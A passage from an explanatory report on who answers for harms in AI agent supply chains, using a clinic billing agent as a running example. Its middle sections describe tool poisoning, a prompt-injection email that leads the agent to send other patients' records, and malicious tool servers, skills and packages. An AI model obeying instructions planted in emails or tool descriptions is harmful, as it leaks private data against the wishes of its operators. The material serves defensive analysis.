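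Penalties that together exceed the loss can solve this problem. A team could pay each member a bonus only if it reaches the target, even if that means throwing money away when it misses. Holmstrom thought someone outside the team should run such a scheme. In the example, an outsider could charge each of the five parties the full 1,000,000 after a leak, and all five would then take their precautions. But D, who earns nothing from the tool, would still face a 5% chance of owing 1,000,000 even if everyone were careful, and would probably stop publishing it. The simple model leaves out that choice because it assumes the team's membership is fixed.

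The result also depends on effort being hidden. If logs or test records show which party skipped its precaution, a penalty can apply to that party alone.

The example assumed that each precaution helps by the same amount whatever the others do. The economist Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, compares three ways in which efforts can combine. With two parties, party i gains vᵢ if the system works and pays cᵢ for each unit of effort xᵢ, so its expected payoff is

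P(F(x₁, x₂)) · vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ

where P is the probability that the system works, and F describes how the efforts combine.

| Case | F(x₁, x₂) | Whose effort sets reliability if each party decides alone | Example in the billing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | x₁ + x₂ | The party with the highest benefit relative to cost, while the other does nothing | Looking for faults in C's shared code |
| Weakest link | min(x₁, x₂) | The party with the lowest benefit relative to cost | Protecting a mailbox password that several parties hold |
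| Best shot | max(x₁, x₂) | The party with the highest benefit relative to cost, while the other does nothing | One gate that checks every outgoing message |

When safety depends on the parties' total effort, the party that cares most relative to its costs works until vᵢP′ = cᵢ. Effort should continue until everyone's combined benefit, (v₁ + v₂)P′, equals the lower of the two costs, so the parties always do too little. The wrong party may also end up doing the work. Clinic F might pay for elaborate checks because it has the most to lose, although D could fix the tool in an afternoon. Varian shows that if the party with the lowest cost has to pay for everyone else's losses as well as its own, it chooses the right amount of effort.

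In the weakest-link case, extra effort by one party is wasted unless the other matches it, so the best level of effort satisfies (v₁ + v₂)P′ = c₁ + c₂. Suppose the five precautions in the example cut the risk by 25 points together, but by nothing if anyone skips theirs. A party with a fifth of the loss would then save 50,000 by spending 30,000, so it would act if it trusted the other four to do the same. If it expected even one of them to skip, it would do nothing. Equal shares of the loss therefore give each party enough reason to act, but a party that can't see what the others are doing may still hold back. Making one party pay for the whole loss also fails, because the others still have to act. Varian's solution is to set a required level of care for each party and make only those who fall short pay.

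In the **best-shot** case, any one of the precautions could remove all 25 points, so one would be enough. A party that bears a fifth of the loss would take the precaution if nobody else were going to, but it would much rather someone else did, so all five may wait for another to act.

Varian finds that when costs vary from party to party, adding more parties makes a total-effort system more reliable, since one of them is likely to have low costs, but makes a weakest-link system less reliable, since one of them is likely to have high costs.

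*Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) shows that a system with more redundancy can be less reliable because people leave the work to each other. For example, suppose one person reviewing messages alone would catch 90% of the bad ones, but two people who rely on each other would each catch 60%. Together, the two would catch only 84%, even if their mistakes are independent.

All of this is theory, and it assumes that parties consider only what they themselves stand to gain or lose. Some of Widder and Nafus's participants worried about their own reputations or what friends would think of their work. D may fix the tool out of pride, but E would be unwise to count on that without asking.

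### Whether spreading the work removes responsibility

Contributors may still be responsible for a harm even if nobody could see everything and nobody had much reason to act. Thompson considers the common excuse, "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If this excuses one person, it also excuses everyone who might have taken their place, so nobody is responsible for something that people plainly did. Thompson instead counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the harm in the absence of other acts that were enough to produce it.

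Ignorance is a better excuse, but only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent. In Thompson's account, an executive can be responsible for a subordinate's mistake without having foreseen it exactly, as long as mistakes of that kind were likely. E can't plead that it never imagined this particular stranger, because anyone who automates a clinic's email should expect some messages from the wrong person. D's ignorance is more excusable because D could guess that people would use the tool to answer email, but not that a clinic would use it to send medical records.

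The division by five in the example also applies only to money. A loss of 1,000,000 only has to be paid once, so if E pays more, the others pay less. Blame has no fixed total to divide. If E ignored a known fault and F turned off its own check, each is fully to blame for what it did, and F's conduct does not make E's any better.

Thompson observes that everyone's individual failings, even added together, may seem too small for the disaster. Thompson's remedy is to appoint particular people in advance to find and correct faults in how the organisation is set up, so that everyone knows whom to blame if the faults remain. These overseers need both independence and inside knowledge, which are hard to combine because inside knowledge tends to come from colleagues and friends. A company can appoint its own overseer, but nobody has the authority to appoint one over A, B, C, D, E and F together.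 E comes closest because it chose the parts.

A common principle is that responsibility follows control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* says it makes no sense to blame someone for an accident they could not have avoided. Cobbe and colleagues apply a similar idea to supply chains. They say accountability should reflect what each party controls and how much it affects the outcome, since some parties only provide supporting services that hardly affect it. On this view, D answers for what the tool returns, E for the agent's permissions, and F for its own settings.

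Parties can choose how much control to have. A gave up the power to cut off careless users when it published the model's weights. If responsibility depended only on present control, A could escape it by publishing. It makes more sense to hold A responsible for the decision to publish, given what A knew then, but not for every later choice by B or E. Large cloud suppliers present the reverse problem. Cobbe and colleagues describe standard contracts in which these suppliers keep the right to change or withdraw a service but disclaim liability for what happens through it.

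Developers can also have partial control over how their work is used. Widder and Nafus suggest that developers ask what their work makes easier or harder, rather than whether they have full control. One participant's team had removed parts of a toolkit that would have made it easy to go from detecting a face in a picture to identifying whose it is. A determined user could still train a face recognition model, but it would take more work.

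Widder and Nafus also draw on the idea of located accountability, from the anthropologist Lucy Suchman. Since nobody can see the whole system, it is unrealistic to ask every developer to foresee every harm. Each should instead answer to the people they actually deal with, on the basis of what they know from their own position. The paper describes three ways to do this:

- Developers can keep their separate modules but add what they know to a record that travels with the component, such as a model card, a short document about a model's uses and limits.
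- Companies can strengthen the links between modules. Customers can ask suppliers harder questions, and contracts can require answers.
- Developers can give up modularity and build software together with the people it will affect. One team created a patient intake form this way, after 19 months of weekly meetings with community health workers and six more months of meetings every two weeks.

The last option gives the closest understanding of how a product is used, but few companies would accept the pace. Better links would have been enough for E, because it would have learned about the missing address if it had asked D what the tool leaves out of an email. But E has to start that conversation, because D doesn't know that E exists. Conversations between neighbouring contributors can also miss a danger that depends on three or more parts at once, so someone still has to examine the whole system.

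### When the nearest person takes the blame

Someone who had very little control can also be held responsible. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this failure after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest the technology absorbs the blame, which protects the technology. Elish's cases include the safety driver in the fatal Uber crash and the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania.

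Workers at the plant were trying to clear a clogged pipe when they accidentally cut off part of the cooling system. The reactor shut itself down, as designed. Backup pumps started, but someone had left valves closed after a test two days earlier, so the water could not get through. A relief valve then jammed open, and cooling water drained away. The control room did not directly display the water level in the steam generator tank, so operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the remaining pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

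Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes. But managers had known for weeks about problems with the clogged pipe and had chosen not to shut the reactor down, and the control room's designers had given the operators misleading information. The managers and designers both had more power over the conditions of the accident than the operators on shift that night.

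These accidents were selected, so they can't show how often blame falls this way, and experiments give mixed results. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports that after a team's decision turned out badly, participants held a person more responsible if the teammate was an AI than if it was another human. But *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites one study in which people blamed an automated driver less than a human driver when both made mistakes, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more. In a third, people held both developers and users responsible for harm by a machine, but expected developers to pay more.

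Having a clerk approve each message at clinic F could be a real safeguard or a crumple zone. The clerk has real control, and can fairly be held responsible for a careless approval, if they see the full address, have time to compare it with the patient's file and are free to refuse. If they see only a name and have two hundred drafts waiting, they have almost no control, but the log will still record that they pressed "send". E designs the approval screen and F sets the workload, so together they determine how much control the clerk has.

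## What happens when an agent picks up tools at run time

The approval screen at clinic F is only one place where someone can stop the billing agent. E chose which tools the agent may use, but for each email the model selects which of them to use, in what order and with what data. The combination of steps that leaked the records may have existed for only a few seconds, and E may never have tested it.

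### One tool call from start to finish

Suppose a patient emails clinic F to ask why a bill went up, and E's billing agent needs D's tool to read the message. D's tool server follows the Model Context Protocol. In the protocol's specification, the "host" is the application that contains the model, here E's agent, and the "client" is a connector inside the host, here part of C's framework.

Months before the call, a developer at E finds D's server in a public registry and adds it to the agent's configuration. In *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) examined 1,723 applications on GitHub that connect to tool servers and found that 85% keep their list of servers in a file. E could stop a harmful tool at this point by reading its code, and the registry could refuse to list it.

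When the agent starts, the client requests a list of tools from D's server. The list gives each tool's name, the inputs it needs and a description in ordinary language. The client then adds the descriptions to the model's context, the text that the model works from (Kraishan, *Same Name, Different Server*, 2026), so D's wording influences what the model does. A malicious author could hide instructions in a description, an attack known as tool poisoning. Under the specification, hosts should distrust descriptions unless they come from a trusted server, so C could build in a check on them, or E could replace them with its own.

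The model compares the task with the tool descriptions and generates a request for D's tool. How A and B trained the model affects whether that request is sensible. The specification requires the host to get the user's explicit consent before running the tool. An earlier revision, Model Context Protocol (2025), also recommended that a person always be able to refuse a call. But the protocol can't enforce these rules. C's code and E's settings determine whether anyone at F sees a request, and F may have consented only once, when it installed the product.

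D's code then runs either on a machine that E or F controls or on D's own. If it runs on E's or F's machine, it may have access to the user's files, network and passwords unless someone has isolated it. If it runs on D's machine, D can change it without E installing anything. D still learns little about why its code was called. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, no session now links a request to earlier ones.

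Finally, the text of the email enters the model's context alongside E's instructions. C's framework could mark it as outside material, and E could forbid certain actions once the agent has read such material. Otherwise, the loop starts again, and a stranger's words can influence the model's next step.

E has the most chances to intervene because every description, request and result passes through its agent. D cannot intervene after publishing the code unless it also runs the server.

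### Skills and other agents

An agent usually receives a skill as a single text file. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes what the file requests, what the host allows and what the agent does. A file that is harmless on one host can be dangerous on another.

Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, warns that a skill has the same authority as the agent, so a malicious skill can act through accounts the agent is already logged in to. The person who installs a skill can prevent this by reading the skill first, and E can prevent it by limiting what the agent may do, whatever its instructions. If E's product lets clinic staff add skills, someone at F could, without E knowing, install one for writing insurance letters.

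Delegation adds another organisation's model. E's agent might hand an insurance question to an insurer's agent, which has its own tools and permissions. The danger is mostly in the access passed along with the job. If E's agent forwards its own access token, the digital key that lets it into the records system, the insurer's agent can read whatever E's agent could, and the system's log will still show E's token. Kraishan estimated that about 0.5% of tool servers have a similar fault, passing a caller's token on to another service. E could prevent this by giving the insurer's agent a separate token that covers one patient and expires within minutes. The insurer could refuse tokens that allow more than the job needs.

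### How an email can cause the leak

In the accidental leak, a stranger who had the same name as a patient asked an ordinary question, and the agent sent them the patient's record. The same permissions also make a deliberate attack possible.

| Permission | Who granted it | Why it seemed reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Read incoming email | F | The agent has to know what patients are asking |
| Look up patient records | F | It can't explain a bill without them |
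| Reply without approval | E | Replies only go to people who wrote first |

The stranger sends an email telling the agent to include other patients' records in its reply. D's tool delivers the text accurately. The model receives E's instructions and the stranger's in the same context, and although it will often ignore the stranger's, it may sometimes follow them. This attack is called prompt injection. If it works, the agent looks up the records and sends them, using only tool calls that E and F had allowed. E's reason for permitting automatic replies doesn't help, because the stranger did write first.

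Removing any of the three permissions would have blocked this attack. Without access to the mailbox, the agent would never have read the instructions. Without access to the records, it would have had little to send beyond what was already in the mailbox. Without automatic replies, a clerk would have had a chance to notice. But there was a good reason for each permission, so a reviewer considering them one at a time would probably have approved all three.

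A and B could train the model to resist such instructions, which would make the attack less likely to work but not impossible. E could do more, for example by using ordinary code outside the model to limit each lookup to the patient whose registered address matches the sender's. D would need to return the full address for that check to work.

Someone can also tamper with a package by changing the code of a tool or library that people already trust, or by publishing a harmful copy under a familiar name. The data can then leak even if the model behaves perfectly.

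### Three attacks on agent tooling

The first known malicious tool server in real use closely resembled D's. In September 2025 the security company Koi found that postmark-mcp, a free tool that let agents send email, was secretly copying every message to its developer's server. The first fifteen versions had worked normally, and the developer added the copying to the sixteenth with a single line of code. Postmark, the email company whose name the package used, was not involved.

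The fifteen good versions all came out within about two days. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and the harmful version to 17 September. A public malware database listed the package on 26 September (OSV, *MAL-2025-47604*, 2025). The developer deleted the package after Koi got in touch, but copies already installed kept forwarding email. Koi's estimate that 300 organisations were affected is a guess. It assumes that a fifth of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use and that each came from a separate organisation.

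The largest attack by number of items hit ClawHub, the public registry of skills for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became very popular in early 2026. Koi (2026) checked all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and judged 341 malicious, 335 of them apparently from one campaign. Most of the malicious skills included instructions to first install an extra program that stole passwords and other data. By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills, and the registry had grown to more than 10,700.

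*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) cites a different security team that had already traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts by 5 February. The two teams evidently counted differently. Their figures are for skills, not victims, and ClawHub's download counts can't be used to estimate the number of victims because the attackers had inflated them. Publishing a skill required only a single file and an account more than a week old.

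The response took about a week. Secure Blink, a security news site, dates the first harmful uploads to 27–29 January and Koi's audit to 1–2 February. Within another day or so, OpenClaw's creator added a way for users to report skills. Koi also sent ClawHub a list of skills to remove.

The third attack hit LiteLLM, a software library that many agent developers use to connect to models from different companies. On 24 March 2026, attackers used PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, to publish two versions that stole passwords and access keys. PyPI isolated them after about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack to an access token exposed by Trivy, a compromised security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used to check their code.

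Even that was long enough for 46,996 downloads, according to the AI company FutureSearch. Automated systems probably made many of these, so the number of affected organisations is likely to be much smaller. FutureSearch was also the first to report the problem to PyPI, as it describes in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). LiteLLM's maintainers replaced their credentials, hired outside investigators and paused new releases until they had a clean version six days later.

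In all three cases, someone other than the maintainer reported the problem. E could have been running any of these components without knowing anything was wrong, and a company like E can hardly expect an outside researcher to examine every small tool it uses.

New cases have kept appearing. In November 2026, *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reported a harmful add-on in the marketplace of Cursor, a popular AI coding program. In December, *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (The Hacker News, 2026) described fake cryptocurrency tools that launched malware before the agent made any tool calls.

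### How common the problems are

Incidents show what can happen but are weak evidence about the typical tool. The best evidence on tool servers comes from Kraishan's census of the official registry and the live tests in *Exposed by Design* (2026). The best evidence on skills is in Xiong and Zhang and in *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026).

| Study | Sample | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
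| Kraishan | 14,353 tool servers, August 2026 | Automated code scan, corrected using a hand-checked sample | About 7.6% had a serious weakness |
| *Exposed by Design* | 414 tool servers on the public internet, July 2026 | Live tests | 68 reportable vulnerabilities |
| *From Instructions to Exploits* | 66,157 ClawHub skills, April 2026 | Automated screening, then manual review | 627 malicious skills, or 0.9% |
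| Xiong and Zhang | 61,990 ClawHub skills, June 2026 | Comparison of three security scanners | The scanners disagreed on 38% of skills |

Most of the weaknesses in Kraishan's census were careless settings. About 6.8% of servers accepted connections without checking who was connecting. The scan put serious weaknesses at 11.1%, but when Kraishan checked a sample by hand, only 56% were real. Only one person did that checking, and the scan looked for suspicious patterns without testing whether anyone could exploit them. The live tests in *Exposed by Design* avoid that problem but cover far fewer servers. In those tests, 91.8% of servers lacked OAuth, a common way to control access, although some may use another method or offer nothing private.

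Kraishan's scan found no poisoned tool descriptions, although *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) cites an earlier study that found signs of tool poisoning in 5.5% of 1,899 servers. The two studies used different detectors and collections of servers, and Kraishan's detector would miss well-disguised instructions. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) identified only six suspicious descriptions in another large registry. Obvious poisoning is probably rare, but the rate of hidden poisoning is unknown.

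The share of malicious skills on ClawHub seems to have fallen from about 12% in Koi's first audit to 0.9% in April, though the two studies used different methods. The April figure is also misleading, because two publishers were behind 552 of the 627 malicious skills. The other 75 made up about one in 900 skills in the registry. ClawHub later removed those two publishers' malicious skills. The true total could be higher, since the researchers reviewed only the 2,473 skills that their software had flagged.

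E can't easily tell which tools are safe. Kraishan found almost no relationship between a server's popularity and the number of problems in its code. On ClawHub, 78% of skills had neither a star nor a comment, so there was usually no sign that anyone had looked at them. Automated scanners help only partly. Xiong and Zhang had two people review 180 skills and decide which deserved a closer look. Three scanners caught between 22% and 61% of the skills the reviewers picked, after adjusting for how the sample was drawn.

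### What differs from ordinary software

A security engineer would have recognized most of these attacks ten years ago. LiteLLM and postmark-mcp were ordinary registry packages. *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 malicious skills and found that 86% relied on a fake prerequisite, a trick that needs no special weakness in an AI model. It concludes that most of the skills were existing kinds of supply-chain abuse in a new setting.

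The main novelty is how the parts are combined. When programmers use an ordinary library, they write each call to it in their code, so a reviewer can find the calls before the program runs. Majeed and colleagues point out that with a tool server, the model decides which tool to call and when. A reviewer can learn from E's code which calls are possible, but needs a log of the run to see which ones the model made.

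The model's choice also depends on natural-language descriptions, so rewording one can change the agent's behaviour even if all the code stays the same. Kraishan found that 41% of 8,900 servers with more than one published version had changed their description or destination while keeping the same identifiers. Many of these edits were surely harmless, but 370 servers had moved to a different internet host under the same name, and neither the registry nor an installed agent could distinguish a routine move from a hostile takeover. The registry also keeps no record of the tools' own definitions, so E couldn't use it to check whether D had rewritten one.

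Sometimes the model also chooses what to install. Zorz (2026), in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*, reports that coding agents install abandoned tool servers that appeared in their training data, including some with serious flaws that nobody will fix. If F's agent could add tools this way, perhaps no person would have chosen the combination that caused a leak, which would be a problem for liability rules based on people's choices.

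### Pins, sandboxes and narrow permissions

E can reduce this freedom by fixing the version of each part, confining what the code can reach and limiting what the agent may do. These restrictions restore much of the control that developers have over ordinary software.

Pinning means installing one exact version and changing it only on purpose. In the LiteLLM attack, pinning protected people who used LiteLLM's official ready-made installation, while people who asked for the latest version during those 40 minutes got the malware. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) cites an analysis which found that 88% of 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM had not pinned it in a way that would have kept the bad versions out.

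Pinning has limits. E can pin a copy of D's code, but if D runs the server, E can pin only its address. Kraishan suggests that agents remember the address and the package's digital fingerprint from the first use, and warn the user if either changes. Pinning also fails if the agent does not check that the installed code matches the pinned version, a flaw that *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes in four major coding agents. And a pinned tool misses security fixes until someone updates it, so E has to keep reviewing new versions.

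A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits which files, networks and accounts a program can reach. It can limit the harm from a tool that is malicious from the start, such as the fake cryptocurrency servers, which did their damage before an approval screen could have appeared. It is unclear how many developers use sandboxes, because Majeed and colleagues measured only logging, lists of allowed tools and approval steps.

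They found that 91% of applications kept logs and 77% let users switch particular tools or servers on and off. Only 37% could pause and ask a person before a tool ran, and 20% had neither an approval step nor a list of allowed tools. These figures describe features in the code, which users may turn off. The sample also left out projects with fewer than ten stars on GitHub, and about a fifth of the applications were tools for developers, so the figures may not match the products that clinics buy.

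These protections would help clinic F much more against a tampered package than against the malicious email. Pinning D's tool would not stop the email attack, because nobody changed the code. Sandboxing the tool would not stop it either, because the tool only read the mailbox, as it was supposed to. A list of allowed tools would include all three that the attack needed. To stop the attack, E would have to narrow the agent's permissions so that it can open only the record of the patient whose registered address sent the email, and can reply only to that address. Patients who write from a new address would then have to wait for a clerk.

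## What maintainers, registries, licences and contracts can require

Company E can narrow its own agent's permissions without asking anyone, but it can't order D to return senders' full addresses or B to run new tests after every update. Private rules can sometimes get other parties to make such changes. Maintainers decide what goes into a component, registries choose what to list, licences attach conditions to use, and contracts bind whoever signs them. These rules work best on people who still need something from the rule-maker, and someone who already has a working copy of a free component may not.

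### Maintainers

A maintainer looks after an open-source project by reviewing proposed changes, fixing flaws and publishing new versions. C maintains the agent framework and influences safety mainly through its default settings. If the framework had held every outgoing email for approval by default, E would have had to deliberately turn that setting off to let the agent reply by itself.

Strict defaults can be unpopular. The maintainers of OpenClaw, the open-source agent whose skill registry attackers flooded in early 2026, describe this problem in GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*. Users complained when the project tightened restrictions on the agent's workspace, but looser settings risked security incidents. An open-source licence also lets E change the code, so C can't stop E from switching a default off.

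C also decides which changes to accept from other people, and checking them takes time. Some contributors to OpenClaw used automated tools to submit hundreds of changes each. Others copied people's proposals to collect badges for accepted work, and the maintainers had been using those badges to judge whom to trust.

Most maintainers are unpaid, according to Tidelift's *60% of maintainers are (still) not paid for their work*, which describes a mid-2024 survey of more than 400 maintainers. According to *Survey Finds Compensation Drives Better Open Source Software Security Behavior*, 53% of paid maintainers had several people review changes, compared with 27% of unpaid ones. Pay may not be the cause, since companies probably prefer to fund projects that are already well run. Tidelift also had a commercial interest in finding that pay helps, because it sold a service that paid maintainers.

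Unpaid maintainers can stop work at any time. IT Brew's *The challenge of continuity in open-source development* (2026) cites an estimate by the security company Sonatype that up to 15% of the open-source components in companies' software are abandoned or no longer supported. If C quit, E could maintain the code itself or switch to another framework, but it couldn't require C to continue.

### Registries

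A registry can set conditions for publishing, check submissions and take entries down. The official registry for Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers deliberately does little of this. Publishers must prove that they control the name they publish under, for example through a GitHub account or a web domain. The registry leaves code scanning to others, according to Model Context Protocol.

Under the MCP Registry's *Moderation Policy*, moderators remove malware, spam, illegal content and servers that don't work. They keep servers that are buggy or have security vulnerabilities, and users "should assume minimal-to-no moderation". D's tool isn't malware and does what its documentation describes, so it would stay listed even if someone reported the missing address.

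When the MCP Registry's moderators remove a server, they mark its entry as "deleted" but usually leave the details readable. Operators of other catalogues that copy from the registry then have to decide whether to drop the server. The registry's *Terms of Service* (2025) offer the service "as is", with no guarantee that anything listed is safe.

Unit 42 reports that the early attacks led ClawHub, OpenClaw's registry for skills, to screen skills with VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service. According to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, users can report a skill, and ClawHub can hide it, hold it for review or ban its publisher. It also checks publishers daily for signs of abuse, which can trigger an automatic warning and later an automatic penalty. But ClawHub doesn't repair other people's skills, and it refers anyone who finds an unintentional flaw to the publisher.

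The owner of a more selective catalogue can promise more about the tools in it. Docker (2025), a company whose software packages programs into isolated containers, ties each MCP server it builds to an exact version of the source code, so that users can tell what they are running. Selection also helps reduce clutter. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol* (2025) gathered 17,630 entries from six marketplaces and found that more than half of the listed projects were invalid or of low value. E could decide to use only tools from a selective catalogue, but the catalogue's owner couldn't stop D from publishing somewhere else.

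### Foundations and the people who decide

A company that controlled a protocol could change it to suit itself, at the expense of everyone who had built on it. This is one reason to hand a protocol to a foundation. MCP now belongs to the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation launched in December 2025. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) reported that by October 2026 it had 305 member organisations and ten projects, including A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, and Agent Skills, a common format for skills.

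The foundation's board decides on budgets, members and new projects, while each project runs its own technical affairs, as Model Context Protocol (2025) announced when it joined. The protocol's current Model Context Protocol governance rules work as follows:

- Anyone can contribute, and major changes to the specification start as written proposals.
- A group of core maintainers meets every two weeks to discuss proposals and vote on them.
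- Two lead maintainers can veto any decision. They also appoint and remove the core maintainers.
- Only the lead maintainers can propose a change to these rules. Two-thirds of the core maintainers have to approve it, and so does LF Projects, the legal entity that houses the protocol.

People hold these positions as individuals, and no company has a reserved seat. The core maintainers include employees of Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and OpenAI. But both lead maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, work for Anthropic, which created the protocol. Delimarsky took the role in April 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Anthropic's employees therefore still have final authority over a protocol that the company has formally handed over. Soria Parra said in the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Maintainer Roundtable* (2026) that little had changed in the project's governance. The other companies'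 main protection is the open licence, which lets them copy the specification and develop it without Anthropic.

The companies that make the main agent frameworks still control most of them. The foundation's ten projects include goose, an open-source agent from the payments company Block, but not OpenAI's Agents SDK, Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, Microsoft's AutoGen, LangGraph or CrewAI.

OpenClaw has its own non-profit foundation, with paid staff, volunteers and donors that include OpenAI. OpenAI hired the project's creator, Peter Steinberger, in February 2026 (Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*). According to OpenClaw, Steinberger still "keeps making the calls, especially the technical ones", so here too one company employs the person with the most say over the project.

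None of these bodies can require much of E. MCP's maintainers can't enforce the specification's consent rule in E's product, and they have kept the protocol's scope narrow. Ashley (2026) reports in *MCP Dev Summit 2026* that the maintainers don't intend to extend it to identity, monitoring or governance.

### Licences

The MIT and Apache licences provide software "as is", without any warranty that it works or is safe, and disclaim liability for damage. If C and D use such licences, E accepts those terms when it uses the framework and the email tool. However, a court may not always honour the disclaimer, and European law places some duties on organisations that look after open-source software.

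A licence can also restrict what users do. Developer A could forbid medical use without human review, but the condition would reach E only if B included it when uploading its model, and such conditions often get lost. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) traced licences from 364,000 datasets and 1.6 million models into 140,000 applications, and found that 35.5% of the links from models to applications violated the model's licence. If B uploaded its model with a plain MIT label, E would see permission to do almost anything and might never learn of A's condition.

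Even permissive licences, which ask for very little, often go missing from the items labelled with them. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 462 items that 15 prominent organisations on Hugging Face had labelled with permissive licences. Only seven included both the licence text and a copyright notice. A missing notice harms nobody at clinic F, but the finding suggests that E shouldn't rely on a label to learn the terms.

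A can enforce a condition only if it finds out that someone broke it. These studies counted mismatches rather than lawsuits, so they don't show how often developers try to enforce their conditions. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) advises anyone who needs users to comply to add a contract or gated access, where people have to request the files before downloading them. Gated access would let A learn who B is, but E could still download the model from B's page without requesting it from A.

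RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* notes that it isn't settled whether copyright covers model weights. Open-source licences rely on copyright, so if it doesn't cover weights, A may have no claim against a user who never agreed to the licence's terms.

Developers have recently made the terms for some new models more open and for others more restrictive. RedMonk, a technology analyst firm, was tracking 96 models in 2026 and counted 51% as open in some form. The Chinese company Moonshot put a more restrictive licence on its Kimi K3 model than on Kimi K2. Alibaba opened a small version of Qwen 3.8-Max under the Apache licence but restricted commercial use of the largest version. Meta had released the weights of its Llama models but kept their successor, Muse Spark, closed, then promised to open it.

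In August 2026 the Linux Foundation asked the Open Source Initiative to approve OpenMDW-1.1, a licence written for models instead of ordinary software. NVIDIA already uses it for 19 models, but objections to its wording could still prevent approval.

In practice, stricter terms mostly affect later releases. An organisation can keep using the version it has and train it further, as *Project Greenhouse* (2026) points out, although without the original data and training recipe it may eventually be unable to develop that version further. This protects E if A turns greedy, but it also means A can do little to impose a new safety condition on copies people already have.

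### Contracts

Contracts can require more than licences usually do, because a buyer can refuse to pay until the seller agrees. Before buying the billing agent, clinic F could ask E to promise, in a warranty, that the agent sends records only to verified addresses. F could also ask for an indemnity, under which E would cover F's losses if patients made claims over a leak, and for audit rights, which would let F or an outside examiner inspect E's tests and logs. How much F gets depends on its bargaining power, and an indemnity is worth only as much as E can pay.

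E would like similar promises from its own suppliers. *AI and accountability* (2025), by the law firm A&O Shearman, describes companies that build on someone else's model as the "squeezed middle". Their customers may insist on privacy or intellectual property protections that the companies can't get from the model's supplier, and the supplier may not give them enough information to satisfy customers or regulators.

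That is hard even with a supplier who wants the business. E pays nothing to A, B, C or D and has only their licences. It has nobody to ask for a warranty and no right to inspect B's training data. If E promises F that the whole agent is safe, it takes on the risk of four components whose makers have promised nothing.

E could buy some of the missing promises by renting the model from a hosting company under a contract, or by choosing a framework whose maker sells support. It could also pay D to return full addresses and keep the tool up to date. A contract with D is a good way to prevent a leak, but D is a hobbyist, so an indemnity from D would be nearly worthless after a large loss.

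### Two schemes for dividing the work

E and F still need some idea of who should do what before they can write it into a contract. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework*, published in May 2026 by an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), sets out a detailed scheme for companies. Its central rule is that each component or activity should have exactly one accountable party, which answers for the result even if others do some of the work.

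In CoSAI's example, which closely resembles the malicious email at clinic F, a prompt injection attack makes a customer-service chatbot expose personal data. The model's provider is accountable for the model's weakness to such attacks and for documenting it. The cloud platform is accountable for isolating its customers from one another. The application's developer is accountable for the access limits that should have kept the chatbot away from the data, and the organisation using the chatbot for deciding which data it could reach. All four can be accountable without sharing a task because each is responsible for a different safeguard.

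BSA, a trade association of business-software companies, wrote *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain* (June 2026) for policymakers. BSA argues that each company's duties should match what it knows and can do, and distinguishes developers, integrators and deployers. Privacy law already makes a similar distinction between companies that decide how to use personal data and companies that process it for them.

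Neither document discusses a chain quite like E's, but their definitions suggest this division.

| Party | Under CoSAI | Under BSA |
|---|---|---|
| A, base model | Model provider: tests the model and documents its weaknesses | Developer: describes the model's design and training |
| B, fine-tuning | Also a model provider, if its changes are significant | Developer or integrator, since B changes a model but builds no product |
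| C, framework | Framework provider: secures the framework and the way it runs tools | No clear role |
| D, email tool | No clear role; E answers for the connection to the tool | No clear role |
| E, billing agent | Application developer: limits data access and builds in safeguards | Integrator: accounts for its changes and the product it builds |
| F, clinic | User organisation: sets data rules and plans for incidents | Deployer: oversees the agent, reviews its output and handles complaints |

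CoSAI's treatment of D's tool is sensible. E chose the tool and can test what it returns, so E should be responsible for connecting it to patient records. BSA leaves this question open because it has no category for people who publish free tools or frameworks. A law that copied BSA's three roles would have the same gap.

CoSAI's rule of one accountable party weakens as agents become more independent. When people step in only for exceptions, the framework's provider shares accountability with the application's developer. E's agent answers email without approval, so it probably falls into this category, and C, as the framework's provider, would share accountability for a product it has never seen. For the most independent agents, CoSAI recommends contract clauses with the framework's provider, but C has no contract with E. CoSAI also makes organisations that run open models on rented machines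 fully responsible for the model's safety, which could shift much of A's and B's responsibility to E.

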